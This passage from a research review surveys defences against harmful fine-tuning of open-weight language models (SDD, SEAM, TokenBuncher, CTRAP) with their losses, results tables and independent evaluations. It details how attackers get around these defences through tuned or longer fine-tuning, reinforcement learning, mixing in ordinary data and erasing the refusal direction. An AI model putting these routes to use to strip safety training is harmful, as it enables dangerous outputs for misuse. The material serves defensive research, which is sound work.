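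A rate of zero does not mean that every answer was harmless. At release, the chat model's average harmfulness rating (lower is safer) was 2.14 with SDD and 1.06 without it, so SDD made the model less safe before any attack. After an attack with 100 examples, the rating was 1.57 with SDD and 4.54 without it.

These scores fit plain resistance at least as well as self-degradation. The chat model's rating was 2.14 both before the attack and after an attack with 10 examples. In the paper's sample answers, the attacked model still changed the subject when asked a simple harmful question.

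The evidence for lost ability comes from two multiple-choice tests, MMLU for general knowledge and OpenBookQA for elementary science. The harmless data were conversations between users and a chatbot.

| Model state | Llama2-7B, MMLU | Llama2-7B, OpenBookQA | Chat version, MMLU | Chat version, OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 38.9% | 31.4% | 46.4% | 33.4% |
| SDD at release | 45.8% | 31.8% | 47.0% | 33.0% |
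| SDD after harmless fine-tuning | 45.9% | 32.6% | 49.1% | 35.0% |
| SDD after harmful fine-tuning | 25.8% | 13.4% | 29.3% | 13.8% |

SDD did not lower scores at release by more than half a point on either test, and later harmless fine-tuning did no damage. Harmful fine-tuning lowered MMLU scores to near the 25% expected from guessing. It lowered OpenBookQA scores to 13% and 14%, well below guessing, since that test also offers four choices. The attacked models probably often failed to answer in the required format, which an attacker might fix more easily than lost knowledge.

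The table doesn't show how an undefended model scores after the same harmful fine-tuning, which is the most important comparison because such training can damage undefended models too. In *TamperBench* (2026), a set of standard tests for attacks on language models, harmful fine-tuning lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, by about 41 points when the attacker chose settings for harmfulness alone. In the SDD experiments, the undefended Llama2-7B-chat clearly kept some ability, since 80% of its answers got the worst harmfulness rating, but the paper doesn't report its scores on the two tests after the attack. Without those scores, nobody can tell how much of the fall in the last row SDD caused.

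## Setting harmful learning against ordinary learning: SEAM and TokenBuncher, 2025

SEAM, which Wang and colleagues present in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, is designed to cause the same kind of collapse as CTRAP and SDD. It adjusts the weights so that updates that teach harmful answers also make the model worse at ordinary text. TokenBuncher, another method from 2025, defends against attackers who use reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own answers rather than from example answers.

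### SEAM's three loss terms

The developer needs 4,000 harmful prompts with harmful answers, which Wang and colleagues took from BeaverTails. The same prompts also need refusals, which GPT-4o wrote, and 4,000 ordinary instructions and answers came from a public collection called Alpaca. Training lowers

L = L_ul + α·L_up + β·L_sd

with α = 1 and β = 0.01.

- L_sd, the self-destructive loss, is the cosine similarity between two gradients, g_a on the harmful answers and g_b on the ordinary ones. The cosine is 1 when the gradients point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are exactly opposed, so lowering it turns them against each other.
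- L_ul, the unlearning loss, is the negative of the loss on harmful answers. Lowering it makes the model worse at producing them, so an attacker needs more steps, and each extra step should do more damage. A logarithm slows this term down as the harmful loss grows, which keeps it from wrecking the model.
- L_up, the utility preservation loss, is the usual loss on the refusals.

The Alpaca data only supply the direction of g_b. No term in the total loss directly rewards good answers to ordinary prompts. Wang and colleagues report that training on refusals preserved the model's abilities better. When they removed L_up, the model scored close to random guessing on general tests.

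### Estimating the gradient without the Hessian

To lower L_sd, the developer has to know how the two gradients change as the weights move. These rates of change form the Hessian, a table with one entry for every pair of weights. For a model with seven billion weights, the table would have 49 billion billion entries.

SEAM needs only the Hessian's effect along one direction, which it can estimate from two gradients without building the full Hessian. For example, a single weight θ with the loss θ⁴/4 has the gradient θ³, which is 1 at θ = 1 and 1.003003 at θ = 1.001. Dividing the difference by 0.001 gives 3.003, close to the exact rate of change of 3.

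For the cosine, the estimate is

∇L_sd ≈ (1/ε) · [ (g_b(θ + ε(ḡ_a − c·ḡ_b)) − g_b(θ)) ÷ ‖g_b(θ)‖ + (g_a(θ + ε(ḡ_b − c·ḡ_a)) − g_a(θ)) ÷ ‖g_a(θ)‖ ]

Here ‖ ‖ is a gradient's length, ḡ_a and ḡ_b are the gradients rescaled to length 1, c is their cosine, and ε is a small distance, 0.001 by default. The first fraction measures how the ordinary gradient changes when the weights move slightly in the harmful direction, with the part along the ordinary gradient removed. The second swaps the two gradients' roles. This term therefore needs four gradients per update.

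Wang and colleagues prove that the error shrinks in proportion to ε, but in practice a very small ε leads to rounding errors. When ε was 0.000001, or 0.01 or more, either the released model lost ability or the trap became weaker.

### One step, and what one step leaves out

Researchers who train one model on several tasks know opposed gradients as a nuisance. Shi, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Recon*, call two gradients conflicting when their cosine is below zero, and try to remove the conflict. They also give the formula that explains why SEAM creates one. After a small step of size η against the harmful gradient, the two losses change by about

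harmful loss: −η·‖g_a‖²
ordinary loss: −η·‖g_a‖·‖g_b‖·cos

If both gradients have length 1, their cosine is −0.5 and η is 0.1, the harmful loss falls by 0.1 and the ordinary loss rises by 0.05. The rise also depends on the length of the ordinary gradient g_b, which L_sd does not include. If g_b has length 0.2, the ordinary loss rises by only 0.01.

This calculation holds for one small step from the released weights. Each step changes both gradients, and L_sd does not constrain the cosine at the weights an attacker reaches later, so experiments are needed to show whether a hundred steps keep damaging the model.

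The calculation also assumes that the attacker follows the harmful gradient alone. In *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2021) look for updates that lower every loss at once. With two losses, such an update exists unless the gradients are exactly opposed or one of them is zero. In the example, the sum of the two gradients also has length 1, so the attacker can take a step of the same length against the sum.

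| Step of length 0.1 | Harmful loss | Ordinary loss |
|---|---|---|
| Against the harmful gradient | −0.10 | +0.05 |
| Against the sum of both gradients | −0.05 | −0.05 |

The attacker learns the harmful task half as fast, without harming the model's ordinary performance. A stronger conflict between the gradients slows learning further. At a cosine of −0.9, the best step of this length lowers each loss by only 0.022. But SEAM would have to push the cosine to −1 to rule out steps that lower both losses, and an attacker can approximate those steps by mixing ordinary text into the training data.

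### Attacks on Llama-2-7B

Wang and colleagues assume an attacker who has the model's weights. Their standard attack fine-tunes the chat version of Llama-2-7B on 1,000 harmful examples for 250 steps, or one pass through the data. The harmfulness score is the average score a classifier gives the label "harmful" on BeaverTails prompts. The general score is the average accuracy on four multiple-choice tests, where guessing gives roughly 25%. Apart from the first row, the figures are averages of 20 runs.

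| Learning rate | Undefended, harmfulness | Undefended, general | SEAM, harmfulness | SEAM, general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 5.0 | 51.6 | 5.0 | 50.8 |
| 0.00002 | 47.3 | 51.7 | 2.6 | 47.9 |
| 0.00005 | 77.5 | 50.6 | 3.1 | 42.7 |
| 0.00008 | 80.4 | 49.7 | 5.5 | 39.3 |
| 0.0001 | 78.8 | 49.8 | 0.2 | 25.8 |
| 0.0002 | 79.5 | 50.2 | 0.0 | 26.6 |

The undefended model kept its general score at every learning rate, so harmful fine-tuning alone did not cause the fall. The SDD paper does not include this comparison.

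The table shows two kinds of protection. At the lower rates, the SEAM model mostly behaved as if its safety training were almost intact. After the attack at 0.00005, when asked how to crack a game, it refused and suggested buying the game. After the attack at 0.0001, it answered the same question with disconnected words such as "a", "to" and "the".

Wang and colleagues count a model as compromised if its harmfulness score is above 10% and its general score is above 30%. By this standard, none of their eleven main attacks on Llama-2-7B succeeded, including some with 10,000 examples, LoRA or a different optimizer. The standard is fairly strict on the defender, since a general score of 30% is barely better than guessing.

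On four other models, two of the 20 results do break it. Llama-3 with three billion weights scored 17.5 for harmfulness and 40.4 for general ability after the attack at 0.0001, and the eight-billion version scored 12.6 and 35.5 after the attack at 0.00005. Both harmfulness scores are far below the undefended models' scores of about 78.

The self-destructive loss causes the collapse. Without it, attacks left the general score largely unaffected. The collapse also depends on the loss's weight, β. With β at 0.0001, the attack at a learning rate of 0.0001 succeeded outright, with a harmfulness score of 67.5 and a general score of 47.3, while the model collapsed with β at 0.001 or more.

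### Ordinary users and mixed data

At release, SEAM cost Llama-2-7B less than a point of general ability. Users could also still fine-tune it for harmless tasks.

| After harmless fine-tuning | Undefended | SEAM |
|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative sentences (SST2) | 94.0% | 94.4% |
| News topics (AGNEWS) | 90.0% | 89.7% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 18.8% | 17.3% |
| Open-ended instructions (AlpacaEval) | 40.4% | 43.7% |
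| Medical questions | 51.2% | 51.8% |
| Questions on law and politics | 52.8% | 53.5% |

Wang and colleagues also tested an attacker who tries to minimize both losses at once. They added the loss on Alpaca to the attacker's harmful loss, with a weight between 0.01 and 0.2, at a learning rate of 0.00005. The SEAM model did not collapse, and its general score stayed between 42.9 and 44.6, slightly above the 42.7 it had without the added term. Its harmfulness score rose steadily with the weight, from 3.1 to 9.4, but stayed low compared with the undefended model's 65.7 at the largest weight.

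This means an honest customer whose data contain a few harmful examples would probably not end up with a ruined model, but it is less reassuring about attackers. At the largest weight tested, the score of 9.4 was just under the limit of 10, and the model kept most of its abilities. The test also used a learning rate at which SEAM models don't collapse anyway. Ordinary data would help an attacker most at higher rates, where harmful data alone destroy the model.

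### Harms missing from the defender's data

Wang and colleagues trained a SEAM model on the first seven of the 14 BeaverTails categories and attacked it with examples from the others.

| Learning rate | Undefended, harmfulness | SEAM, harmfulness | SEAM, general |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00002 | 27.1 | 11.7 | 49.7 |
| 0.00005 | 78.5 | 1.5 | 47.7 |
| 0.00008 | 79.2 | 0.0 | 37.3 |
| 0.0001 | 79.6 | 0.0 | 33.7 |

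Most of the protection carried over to the new categories. However, the weakest attack produced a model that counts as compromised under the paper's rule and kept nearly all its general ability. The collapse was also less complete. At a learning rate of 0.0001, the general score was 33.7, compared with 25.8 when the defender had examples from every category. Both halves came from one dataset with one style of question and answer, so the test provides little evidence about very different harms, such as technical help with weapons.

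### Adaptive attacks and attempts at repair

An appendix covers attackers who know about the defense. One adds random noise to the gradients, another adds a term that pushes the two gradients back into alignment, and a third freezes layers 10 to 20, which researchers often regard as critical. The table shows selected results, including attacks at very low learning rates.

| Attack on SEAM | Harmfulness | General |
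|---|---|---|
| Strongest gradient noise, learning rate 0.0001 | 1.8 | 24.8 |
| Reversed self-destructive loss, 0.00005 | 8.2 | 35.5 |
| Middle layers frozen, 0.0001 | 6.4 | 37.3 |
| LoRA on all the main weight matrices, 0.00005 | 8.6 | 45.3 |
| 2,500 steps at 0.000005 | 9.7 | 40.5 |
| 12,500 steps at 0.000001 | 9.9 | 39.2 |
| 50,000 steps at 0.000001 | 0.0 | 25.7 |

All of these stay below the limit of 10, though two only just. They also show the intended dilemma, since the slow attack made the model somewhat more harmful after 12,500 steps, but the model collapsed after 50,000.

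One attack that involves no fine-tuning defeated SEAM. Earlier research had found that chat models represent refusal along a single direction in their internal features, and that editing the weights to erase this direction stops the models from refusing. After this edit, 98% of harmful requests succeeded on the SEAM model, compared with 99% on the undefended one. SEAM's trap responds to harmful gradients, which the edit doesn't produce. Wang and colleagues reduced the success rate to 36% by also fine-tuning the SEAM model on 500 more varied refusals.

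They then tried to repair a collapsed model, using 10,000 examples and 50 passes through the data at a learning rate of 0.00005. This raised its general score from 24.5 to 25.5 with ordinary examples, 24.9 with harmful ones and 25.8 with an even mixture, all about half of the original 51.6. They conclude that a full repair might take as many resources as training from scratch.

An attacker with a copy of the released weights doesn't need to repair a collapsed model, because they can discard it and start again with a gentler training recipe. A table in the TokenBuncher paper lists one 250-step attack from the SEAM experiments as taking 0.67 hours on a single H100 graphics processor, so the attacker loses about 40 minutes with each collapse.

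### Attacks by reinforcement learning

SEAM, like CTRAP and SDD, is designed to defend against supervised fine-tuning, in which an attacker trains the model on example answers. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Token Buncher* that reinforcement learning is the greater danger. With this method, the attacker needs harmful prompts but no example answers. For each prompt the model writes several answers, a separate classifier scores how harmful they are, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

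TokenBuncher compared supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as attacks on Qwen2.5-7B, a chat model from Alibaba, using StrongREJECT, a set of 313 harmful prompts. Supervised fine-tuning at a common learning rate raised the share of harmful answers from 5.8% to 65.5%, but cut the model's score on school mathematics from 89.4% to 33.2%. Reinforcement learning raised the harmful share to 78.6% in 100 steps and 1.67 processor-hours, and left the mathematics score at 89.2%. An attacker can therefore use reinforcement learning to avoid the damage that supervised fine-tuning does to an undefended model.

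### Why certainty starves the training

TokenBuncher lowers the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, −Σ p·ln p, on harmful prompts, so that nearly all the probability falls on one token at each step. The entropy is 0.69 when two tokens are equally likely and 0.06 when the split is 99% to 1%.

GRPO, a common algorithm for this kind of training, depends on uncertainty because it learns from differences between the model's answers. It scores a group of answers, subtracts the group's average from each score and divides by the spread. If four answers score 0, 0, 0 and 1, their adjusted scores are −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 and 1.73, and training favours the fourth. If the model gives the same refusal four times, every adjusted score is zero and the attacker has no better answer to reinforce.

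Feng and colleagues prove a general version:

‖∇J‖ ≤ C·√H

J is the attacker's expected reward, including a penalty for drifting too far from a reference model, H is the model's entropy on the attacker's prompts, and C depends on the largest possible reward and on the network. Reducing H to a hundredth of its value reduces the largest possible gradient to a tenth. However, the theorem treats a whole answer as one choice, while the method lowers the average entropy per token. A 300-token answer averaging 0.01 per token has a total entropy of 3, so the bound is looser than it would be if the total entropy were 0.01.

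Research on training models to reason gives some independent support. *No Free Lunch* (2025) cites an empirical formula in which performance equals −a·exp(H) + b, where H is entropy. Performance rises as entropy falls and stops at b − a when entropy reaches zero. *Addressing Performance Saturation for LLM RL via Precise Entropy Curve Control* (2026) also links stalled training to collapsed entropy, and its method keeps models improving by controlling entropy. But *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that entropy is not a reliable guide to performance on most benchmarks.

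Feng and colleagues first lowered the entropy directly, by gradient descent. This reduced harmful answers from Qwen2.5-7B after an attack only from 78.6% to 42.5%, because the model was still uncertain about some prompts it had not seen in training. They then used reinforcement learning for the defence as well, rewarding low entropy, so that the model explores many answers and learns to avoid uncertainty in all of them. This reward applies to 10,000 harmful prompts. On 800 harmless prompts, the reward instead favours staying close to the original model's predictions.

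The entropy reward does not measure refusals, so the method depends on the model already refusing most harmful prompts. This may explain its weaker result on a reasoning model from the DeepSeek family, which gave harmful answers to 37.4% of the StrongREJECT prompts before any defence. TokenBuncher lowered this rate to 12.1%, and it was 12.5% after an attack.

### Noise among the unlikely tokens

Even when a model's refusals have low entropy, an attack can make it comply again. Suppose a refusal's first token has a probability of 99.9%, and "Sure" has 90% of the remaining 0.1%. If an attack halves the refusal token's probability without changing the proportions among the other tokens, the probability of "Sure" rises to about 45%.

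The second part of TokenBuncher, the Token Noiser, removes those proportions. It trains the model towards a target in which the preferred token keeps 99% and random weights divide the other 1% among the rest of the vocabulary. The weights change at each step, so over time the 1% is spread almost evenly. With 100,000 other tokens, the same attack would raise "Sure" to only about 0.0005%, and nearly all the freed probability would go to irrelevant tokens. The model therefore writes more nonsense as the attacker pushes it further from its refusals. Training lasts 200 steps. The first eighth uses only the entropy reward, and the rest alternates between the reward and the noise.

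The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B after an ordinary attack and after one that also rewards the model for being uncertain. The last column covers WMDP-evil, a set of multiple-choice questions on hazardous subjects that Feng and colleagues rewrote to state a malicious purpose.

| Defence | Attack | Harmful answers | School mathematics | WMDP-evil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low entropy only | Ordinary | 2.2% | 89.0% | 46.7% |
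| With Token Noiser | Ordinary | 0.3% | 68.8% | 8.0% |
| Low entropy only | Rewards uncertainty | 71.9% | 87.8% | 39.2% |
| With Token Noiser | Rewards uncertainty | 1.6% | 58.4% | 6.6% |

The noise prevented an attacker who knew about the defence from undoing it. With the noise in place, the attack also reduced the model's general ability, but the model still solved 58% of school mathematics problems, so it did not collapse as a SEAM model does. The WMDP-evil scores are well below the 25% expected from guessing, which probably reflects refusals and garbled answers more than lost knowledge.

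### Comparison with CTRAP and SEAM

Feng and colleagues attacked the other defences with four reinforcement-learning algorithms. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-7B, with GRPO as the attack. The last column is the share of harmless questions the model answers in XSTest, a test for excessive refusal.

| Defence | Harmful answers after attack | School mathematics at release | MMLU-Pro at release | Harmless questions answered at release |
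|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.6% | 89.4% | 57.2% | 98.4% |
| CTRAP | 68.7% | 60.2% | 27.6% | 80.0% |
| SEAM | 71.9% | 36.4% | 47.1% | 59.6% |
| TokenBuncher | 0.3% | 87.6% | 56.1% | 96.0% |

CTRAP and SEAM gave almost no protection, probably because both are designed for the gradients of supervised training on harmful answers. Reinforcing the model's own fluent answers produces different gradients. The SEAM version of Mistral's Ministral-8B answered only 17.6% of the harmless questions, compared with 96.8% for the original.

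The damage at release is much greater than Wang and colleagues reported for SEAM, which lowered the same Qwen model's general score only from 65.9 to 63.3. Part of the gap may come from the tests, since Wang and colleagues used multiple-choice questions that did not require worked solutions. They also searched for a suitable learning rate for each model and used 0.00006 for this one, whereas Feng and colleagues used 0.00002 throughout. Feng and colleagues also describe SEAM differently, with an unlearning loss that trains refusals and a preservation loss that covers ordinary instructions. Neither loss matches the original, so their SEAM models may not be faithful copies. The harmful-answer column is probably more reliable evidence than the others, because SEAM was never designed for this attack.

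TokenBuncher withstood longer attacks of up to 500 steps, more varied sampling and larger groups of answers, with at most 3.2% of answers harmful. When the attacker trained on unfamiliar prompts that wrapped requests in role-play and invented scenarios, the figure rose to 14.1%. Adding a tenth of those prompts to the defender's data reduced this to zero, but a real defender would have to guess the attacker's style in advance. None of these variations used a higher learning rate, which has defeated several other defences.

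An attacker can also start with supervised fine-tuning and then switch to reinforcement learning. Feng and colleagues tried up to 2,000 supervised steps followed by 100 reinforcement learning steps, and the model's mathematics scores fell as it became more harmful. Training a TokenBuncher model for 500 further steps with SEAM's self-destructive and refusal losses made the scores fall sooner. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that a supervised attacker can still obtain a model that sounds harmful, though a less capable one.

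## Independent tests of self-destructing language models, 2026

Feng and colleagues attacked CTRAP and SEAM with reinforcement learning, which neither method was designed to resist. In 2026 other researchers tested CTRAP and SDD against supervised fine-tuning on harmful answers, the attack both were designed to resist. In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower and colleagues trained for longer than the methods' inventors had, and *TamperBench* searched for the most effective attack settings. Neither study tested SEAM, so the evidence that it resists supervised fine-tuning comes mainly from its inventors.

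Independent tests are scarce partly because testers have to rebuild the models. In February 2026, *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* listed TAR and RepNoise as the only published defences of this kind with models that anyone could download. To test CTRAP, SEAM or SDD, testers have to train a copy from the developers' code or description, and flaws in the copy can make the defence seem weaker than it is.

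### Blocking the harm or spoiling the model

Zloczower and colleagues sorted fifteen defences, twelve of them published since 2025, by their intended effect on the attacker. Twelve of the fifteen, including TAR, RepNoise and Booster, are anchoring defences, which try to keep the harmful loss high so that the model never learns to give harmful answers. The other three, CTRAP, SEAM and SDD, are self-destruction defences, which let the harmful loss fall but try to make the capability loss rise with it.

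The classification follows each method's main aim, though some methods pursue both aims. Besides setting its trap, SEAM trains refusals and raises the loss on harmful data. MLAC, the algorithm behind the 2022 "self-destructing model", counts as an anchoring defence despite that name.

The experiments cover six of the fifteen defences. CTRAP and SDD are self-destruction defences. The other four are Booster, Vaccine, VAA and an unlearning method that was originally designed to remove hazardous biology knowledge and that the researchers adapted. Vaccine trains the model to keep refusing when its internal features are disturbed. VAA gives extra weight to the safety examples the model currently handles worst.

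### Three epochs of harmful training

Zloczower and colleagues applied each of six defences to four chat models with seven or eight billion weights: Llama-2, Llama-3.1, Qwen3 and Zephyr. They then fine-tuned every model with LoRA on 9,000 harmful examples from BeaverTails for three epochs, or 3,375 steps. The attacks in the CTRAP paper had used 500 examples and stopped at 1,000 steps. The researchers repeated each attack at three learning rates, from 0.00001, the rate used in the CTRAP paper, to 0.0001. This made 72 runs, and they attacked the undefended models in the same way.

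At 21 points during each run, they measured harmfulness and general ability. For harmfulness, a judge model from the StrongREJECT project rated each answer to 1,000 new harmful prompts from 0 to 1 by how useful it was for the request. For ability, they averaged accuracy on four multiple-choice tests with 600 questions in total.

The attack included no ordinary text to preserve the model's abilities and was not adapted to any particular defence, so a self-destruction defence should do best against this kind of attack.

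Harmfulness rose between release and the end in all 72 runs, by 0.022 to 0.520, with an average of 0.372. On Llama-3.1 at the highest learning rate, the six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended model at 0.528. The judge rates how useful an answer is, so CTRAP and SDD had barely reduced the attacked Llama-3.1's usefulness for harmful requests.

The paper also gives figures for several other runs at the highest learning rate.

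| Defence | Model | Harmfulness at release | Harmfulness at the end | Ability at release | Ability at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTRAP | Zephyr | 0.028 | 0.521 | 0.574 | 0.501 |
| Vaccine | Llama-2 | 0.013 | 0.393 | 0.451 | 0.537 |
| VAA | Qwen3 | – | 0.241 | 0.455 | 0.255 |
| VAA | Zephyr | – | 0.069 or less | 0.425 | 0.378 |

CTRAP did some of the intended damage to Zephyr, since ability fell by 0.073 while harmfulness rose. But this is far from the collapse CTRAP aims for, in which the model writes "error" over and over. The ability test alone could miss such a collapse, because it only compares the probabilities of the answer letters, and a model that nearly always wrote "error" might still rank them correctly. The harmfulness score shows that no such collapse happened. It averaged 0.521, and no answer can score above 1, so more than half the answers were of some use to the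 attacker.

VAA, an anchoring defence, caused the greatest loss of ability in the table, leaving the attacker with a Qwen3 model that scored close to guessing. VAA on Zephyr was also the only case in which harmfulness stayed low at all three learning rates. However, the defended Zephyr was already much weaker than the original before the attack, scoring 0.425 compared with 0.664.

Zloczower and colleagues report no comparable success for SDD, whose results they show only as curves. They gave SDD a fair test by choosing its settings with a search that balanced low harmfulness against general ability. They describe no such search for CTRAP and used the last version saved before its training stopped early. CTRAP's protection might have lasted longer with better settings, since its inventors found that a badly chosen step size or weight removes nearly all of it. But in the inventors' own tests,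 CTRAP's protection of Llama2-7B was already weakening by 1,000 steps, which is consistent with the new results.

The study is also limited because each run used a single random seed and the same set of harmful examples. It used the 600 ability questions to help choose the settings of four of the defences, so they are not an independent check on those four. The attacks stopped after three epochs, and a longer attack might have got through VAA on Zephyr too.

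An earlier version of the study seems to have gone further. Russinovich (2026), in *Fool's Gold*, cites it under the title *One Step to the Side* and credits it with showing that fine-tuning adapted to the defence defeats this whole class of methods. The revised version varies only the length and learning rate of an ordinary attack, so it provides less evidence about sophisticated attackers but shows how little sophistication an attack needs.

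### Why the protection wears off

Zloczower and colleagues trace the failures to the way each defence represents its future attacker during training. They find four such representations among the fifteen defences:

- A limit on how far the attacker can move the weights or features. Vaccine and VAA train the model to stay safe within that limit.
- The harmful information in the model's features at release, which RepNoise tries to remove.
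- A short simulated attack, as in CTRAP, Booster and TAR.
- A trained link between harmful and ordinary behaviour, as in SEAM and SDD.

CTRAP and SEAM each describe a limited attacker, and nothing enforces the protection once the weights are public. CTRAP's single simulated step and SEAM's opposed gradients both start from the released weights, but thousands of training steps may move a model far from those weights.

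Zloczower and colleagues argue that simulating longer attacks would not solve the problem, because the defender commits to a fixed model before release and the attacker then decides how long to train. They cite research on image classifiers by Carlini and colleagues, who observed in 2019 that an attacker who can run 100 steps can nearly always run 1,000. The whole attack here used at most about 14 million tokens, less than a twentieth of the 300 million that the filtered model in *Deep Ignorance* withstood.

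The account predicts that the defences will erode but not when, and the experiments do not test it directly. They measured how harmful each model became but not, for instance, whether CTRAP's simulated step still led towards collapse at later checkpoints. In most defended runs, harmfulness rose within the first epoch, as it did in the undefended model. This looks more like defences that barely slowed the attacker at these settings than defences that wore away slowly.

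*Antibody* provides better evidence that length matters. It discusses CTRAP's design but does not test it. It does test Booster, which, like CTRAP, simulates a single harmful step, and a version of Booster that also trains the model to keep refusing after that step. The attack fine-tuned Llama-2-7B for 20 epochs on a mix of four-fifths school mathematics problems and one-fifth harmful examples. The scores are the percentage of answers to harmful prompts that a classifier flagged.

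| Examples | Training steps | Booster | Booster with refusals after the simulated step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 625 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 1,000 | 1,250 | 9.1 | 5.3 |
| 1,500 | 1,875 | 31.8 | 28.9 |
| 2,000 | 2,500 | 39.5 | 41.8 |
| 2,500 | 3,125 | 44.5 | 48.5 |

A test that stopped at 500 examples would have made both versions look almost perfect. The longer runs also contain more harmful examples, so the table doesn't separate the effect of longer training from that of more harmful data. *Antibody* varied the number of epochs separately, from 10 to 100, and Booster's score again rose steeply.

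The continued-training experiments left out defences that remove information, but Rosati and colleagues give a theoretical reason to doubt such defences. They show that no measure of how much harmful information a model holds at release can guarantee slow recovery, and they construct a case with no such information that recovers in one gradient step. The earlier model with two weights, whose output is a × b, shows how this can happen. It outputs 0, which reveals nothing about the right answer, whether it starts with a = 0 and b = 1 or with both weights at 0. One step at a learning rate of 1 makes the model exactly right from the first start, but from the second the gradient is zero and plain gradient descent never changes the weights. Rosati and colleagues conclude that a guarantee would have to constrain the path that training takes.

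Newer defences show the same pattern. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (November 2026) proposes a method called BECON and reports that it slows harmful fine-tuning but does not prevent it. Harmfulness rose when the attacker used a higher learning rate or trained for 20 epochs. Under the strongest attacks, TAR and RepNoise ended with scores similar to BECON's.

### Telling a collapsed model from a harmful one

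A self-destruction defence can succeed even when the harmfulness score is high, if the model has become useless. Testers therefore need a rule for deciding when a model has collapsed, and different testers have chosen different rules.

*Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* measures collapse by perplexity, which is e raised to the model's average loss on a text. Training stops if perplexity on a set of Wikipedia articles doubles, which happens when the loss rises by 0.69. The model then counts as collapsed, however harmful its answers look. The original SEAM tests counted an attack as successful only if general ability stayed above a fixed floor of 30%. In *TamperBench*, a successful attack may lower the score on MMLU-Pro, the harder general-knowledge test, by at most a tenth of its pre-attack value.

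Whether an attack counts as successful can depend on the rule used. Zephyr defended with CTRAP lost 0.073 of its 0.574 ability score, or 13%. If the same rules were applied to that score, the attack would count as successful under SEAM's rule but not under the one in *TamperBench*. Neither rule compares the result with an undefended model after the same training, although harmful fine-tuning can damage undefended models too. The paper's text doesn't give the undefended Zephyr's final ability, so it is unclear how much of the 13% loss CTRAP caused.

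The relative limit is a demanding test for a defence like SDD because it excludes every run in which the model degraded as intended, and the defence fails if the attacker finds even one run in which the model did not.

### Forty attempts at each attack

*TamperBench* covers nine kinds of tampering. Two fine-tune the model on harmful examples, one by changing all the weights and the other with LoRA. A third uses harmful examples translated into French. Three are versions of jailbreak-tuning, which adds jailbreak-style wording to the harmful examples. Two fine-tune on harmless text, to see whether safety fails by accident. The last alters the model's internal inputs while it runs, without changing the weights. For each model and each kind of fine-tuning, the researchers ran 40 trials with different settings, such as the learning rate and the number of steps (up to 1,024). They kept the most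 harmful result that stayed within the limit on lost ability.

They first attacked 21 publicly available models with up to eight billion weights, including five versions of Llama-3-8B whose developers had added defences. Harmfulness is again scored from 0 to 1, but a different judge assigned the main scores, so they aren't comparable with those of Zloczower and colleagues. For each model, at least one attack raised harmfulness above 0.74. In a smaller test, the 70-billion-weight Llama-3 was also vulnerable, reaching 0.93 after LoRA fine-tuning on 64 harmful examples.

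The researchers then built seven defences themselves, including SDD, Booster and TAR, on Llama-3-8B, its chat version and Qwen3-8B, giving a second set of 21 defended models. On the chat version and Qwen3, SDD, Booster and two other defences left average harmfulness across the malicious attacks within 0.04 of the undefended model's. TAR did slightly better on the chat version, lowering the average from 0.85 to 0.79, but had no effect on the other two models. No defence withstood the full set of attacks on any of the three models while preserving general ability.

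A separate attempt to reproduce the inventors' main results was more favourable to SDD. The numbers did not match exactly, but SDD did hold against fine-tuning on ten harmful examples. After 50 or 100 examples, the model lost general ability, as the inventors had reported. To get these results, the researchers had to train the defence at 40 times the published learning rate, because they saw little effect at the original rate.

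SDD's central claim therefore has some independent support at the scale on which its inventors tested it, up to about 100 examples with fixed settings. The full attacks used 1,350 examples and 40 trials to find settings that avoided the damage. The resulting model was about as harmful as an undefended one and kept at least nine tenths of its MMLU-Pro score. The study doesn't show whether the extra data or the search made the difference, or how many of the 40 trials led to collapse, which would better indicate the effort an attack requires. If only one setting in 40 worked, SDD would at least multiply that effort, though 40 short training runs still take little compute.

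Searching for better settings can also help the defender. The researchers tuned Booster and a simplified version of TAR against a much weaker attack, with at most 64 steps and 2% harmful data. On Qwen3-8B, harmfulness after this attack was 0.56 with Booster's published settings and 0.07 with the tuned ones. Against the full-strength LoRA attack, every version still scored at least 0.82. The weak attack resembles fine-tuning by a customer whose data contains a few bad examples, so a tuned defence may be useful to a company that sells fine-tuning and controls how long it lasts. The comparison did not include SDD.

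Other defences against harmful fine-tuning also do worse in independent tests than in their developers' own. *TamperBench* cites a 2025 review by Casper and colleagues, who found that developers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps. When others attack the models, the best defences last several hundred steps.

### A trigger that only training sets off

Attackers can outlast a self-destruction defence with longer or better-tuned training, or avoid triggering it by not training the model at all. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, found that SEAM-protected models can be made to answer most harmful prompts without fine-tuning. They trained their own SEAM models on a different dataset from the one SEAM's inventors used, but their result agrees with a test in the SEAM paper's appendix.

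The gap comes from SEAM's design, in which only harmful gradients set off the trap. The released model has to work normally, so it keeps its general knowledge, including any that is dangerous, and relies on refusals to withhold the dangerous part. CTRAP also leaves the released model fully capable, and SDD teaches it to change the subject, so in principle both have the same gap, though Kuo and colleagues did not test them. Filtering dangerous material out of the pre-training data, as in *Deep Ignorance*, avoids the problem for knowledge the model never acquires, but cannot help a model that is already trained.

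Fool's Gold, Russinovich's proposed defence, trains a model to answer hazardous requests fluently but with serious errors if someone strips out its refusals, with nothing to mark which answers are wrong. The model's other abilities should stay intact. Like CTRAP, the method simulates the attack during training and teaches the model how to behave afterwards.

A controlled experiment on Qwen3-14B shows that this kind of training can work. Russinovich trained the model to write a harmless marker phrase in response to certain prompts. One version learned the phrase during the simulated attack, and the other learned it through ordinary training.

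| Training | Marker before refusals are removed | Marker after |
|---|---|---|
| Under the simulated attack | 0.55% | 99.98% |
| Ordinary | 78.31% | 0.14% |

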